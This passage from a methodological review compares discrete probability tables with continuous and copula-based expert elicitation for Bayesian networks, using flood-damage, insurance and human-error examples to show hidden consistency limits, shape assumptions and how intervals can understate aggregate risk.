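The products add up to 0.27, the probability the insurer needs. The calculation assumes that the causes don't overlap and that, once the cause is known, extreme building claims give no further information about car claims. The method's designers report that their experts, who were actuaries, found it easy, but this doesn't show that their answers were accurate.

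### Limits that experts cannot see

An expert can fill in a probability table without contradicting themselves as long as each row adds up to 100%. Quantiles at chosen probability levels are almost as unconstrained, since they only have to be in the right order. Correlations are more awkward because each answer can restrict the next, as the experts on Dutch air handling units discovered. These hidden limits are therefore an obstacle for copula networks but not for continuous elicitation in general.

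Inconsistent judgments can also affect tables when records already establish how often each state of the child variable occurs. Suppose that 20 floods in 100 are deep and 10 in 100 do heavy damage. An adjuster who says that 80% of deep floods do heavy damage has implied 16 such floods, but the records show only 10 floods with heavy damage of any depth. The mistake is obvious if the analyst writes out how many of the 100 floods fall into each combination of depth and damage. Moskowitz and Sarin gave their experts a table of joint probabilities in 1983 to help them catch such mistakes, and Werner and colleagues report large improvements.

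Software can likewise show which values are still possible for the next correlation. But Werner and colleagues warn that fixing the limits in advance can make the questions much less intuitive. The expert may then choose a number because it is allowed.

### Assumptions about shape

Many discrete tables depend on assumed shapes, as continuous distributions do. *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining*, for example, describes a network for the Chatham Rise in the Pacific. Its builders used InterBeta to fill in missing table rows. InterBeta uses beta distributions, and an expert has no more direct evidence for these than for a normal copula.

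The difference is one of degree, but it matters in small models. An analyst who distrusts the beta distribution can ask the adjuster for all nine rows of the damage table. When depth is continuous, the analyst needs an assumption no matter how many questions the adjuster answers. Dividing depth into intervals makes that assumption less visible but does not remove it.

Werner and colleagues found that studies often ask experts only for the strength of dependence and give no reason for the choice of copula. They criticise the wide use of the normal copula in finance before the 2008 crash and suspect that it remained almost as common afterwards. Having to assume a copula gives a careful analyst some reason to prefer a small conditional probability table, but it doesn't explain why analysts accept shortcuts for large tables.

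### The shortage of calibration questions

Testing a judgement about dependence requires records of several variables observed together, which are scarce. This shortage probably does not explain why continuous elicitation has lagged, because it should have held back discrete networks as well. Renooij points out that the events in a network are often unobservable, so the analyst cannot tell experts how well they did. Blomaard and colleagues describe a polar bear network whose eight experts agreed on its tables by circulating a spreadsheet, without any calibration questions.

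Builders of discrete networks often rely on other checks. In *Integrating Surveillance and Stakeholder Insights to Predict Influenza Epidemics*, five experts filled in tables for Queensland over two rounds of workshops and discussed any answers that differed by more than 20%. The team also looked for implausible patterns and compared the results with published studies. Analysts could apply the same checks to continuous distributions.

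The shortage helps explain why researchers have been slow to learn which questions about dependence work. In 2017, Werner and colleagues knew of only one calibration score for judgements of dependence. They also note that many studies test students because experts are expensive.

Mikkola and colleagues argue that a proper test of an elicitation tool needs skilled users who may spend weeks or months on a model. Funders want to see a convincing success before they pay for such work, but researchers need the money to produce one. The team acknowledges that this argument rests partly on their own experience. It also applies to elicitation for single quantities, so it explains why the whole field is small better than it explains why continuous elicitation has lagged behind discrete elicitation.

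### Habits and tools

Discrete methods have had a long head start in practice. Since 1983, for example, engineers have had a standard way to judge whether one human error makes another more likely. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and a formula converts it into a probability:

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

A and B are the two errors, and K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If the second error's probability is 0.01 by itself, it rises to 0.06, 0.15 or just over 0.5 after the first. The numbers are a convention, but an engineer can learn the method quickly and colleagues will recognise it. Werner and colleagues report that many later methods in the field build on it. Experts can also describe a correlation in words, but the analyst then has to choose a copula to work out anything about damage at 2 metres.

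Analysts may still cut continuous variables into intervals out of habit, even though software no longer forces them to. *Uncovering traditional retail location competition with machine learning*, published in 2026, describes this step as necessary to meet the requirements of probability tables. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network to Model the Survival* of pancreatic cancer patients instead kept some variables continuous to preserve information. Five specialists chose the variables for that model and helped refine its graph.

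Elicitation tools are also poorly connected to modelling software. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of Stan, a popular program for statistical models, whose users could not open an elicitation tool for the model they were building. An analyst who wants continuous distributions may therefore have to move the expert's answers between programs by hand, whereas a probability table can go straight into most network software.

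Habit, convenient tools and satisfaction with intervals seem to best explain why so few analysts use continuous elicitation. For copulas, abstract questions and hidden limits add to the problem. The evidence is indirect, because none of these reviews measured how much each cause contributes. A better test would ask similar experts about the same quantities, have some fill in tables and others give continuous distributions, and compare their accuracy, time and confidence.

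### Decisions that need only a threshold

Some analysts would say the lag does little harm. *Using a Bayesian network to classify time to return to sport*, a study of football injuries, argues that people often find categories easier to work with, though it accepts that using them loses some information. For example, "tall" and "short" may be easier to reason about than 183 and 150 centimetres.

The case for discrete elicitation is strongest when a decision has a fixed threshold. Kaikkonen and colleagues found that modellers often took their cut points from policy targets and legal limits. If a fire service evacuates a street whenever the water reaches 1 metre, it needs little more than the probability that the water will reach 1 metre. The AI risk networks that Jackson and colleagues propose are also meant to show when a threshold has been passed.

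But over 30% of the studies in the environmental review gave no method for choosing their intervals, so readers cannot tell whether the intervals suited the decision. Well-chosen intervals can also become unsuitable when the decision changes. For example, if the fire service lowers its threshold to 0.8 metres, analysts cannot calculate the new probability from the old table without assuming how depths are distributed below 1 metre.

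Intervals can give badly wrong results when many small effects add up. Suppose 100 houses are flooded to the same depth W, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 metres. Average damage per house is 10 + 30W thousand euros, and individual houses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 thousand euros. One model uses the exact depth, while the other uses a single interval from 1 to 2 metres and treats the houses as independent within it.

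| | Exact depth | Single interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for one house | €22,000 | €22,000 |
| Expected total damage | €5.5 million | €5.5 million |
| Standard deviation of the total | €0.89 million | €0.22 million |
| Probability that the total exceeds €6.5 million | 17% | About 2 in a million |

The two models give the same result for any single house but different results for the total. Deeper water increases the damage to every house in the street, and the single interval leaves out these shared differences in depth. Intervals of 10 centimetres would remove most of the error, but the adjuster would then have to fill in ten rows or accept a formula that generates them.

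Rare extremes are the other weak point. Suppose an expert says that a tenth of floods do high damage in each of two districts, and that half of the high-damage floods in one also do high damage in the other. An insurer worried about the worst 1% of floods in each district learns almost nothing from this, because the expert's answers are consistent with those floods always coinciding or never coinciding.

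Werner (2018), in *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, developed a method for such cases. The expert first judges how likely two quantities are to fall into each of a few broad regions, then divides the regions that matter most, such as the one where both are extreme. At each step, the analyst calculates which answers are still possible. Werner tried the method with insurers' judgements about terrorism in different regions, where one policy portfolio may have to pay for several attacks at once.
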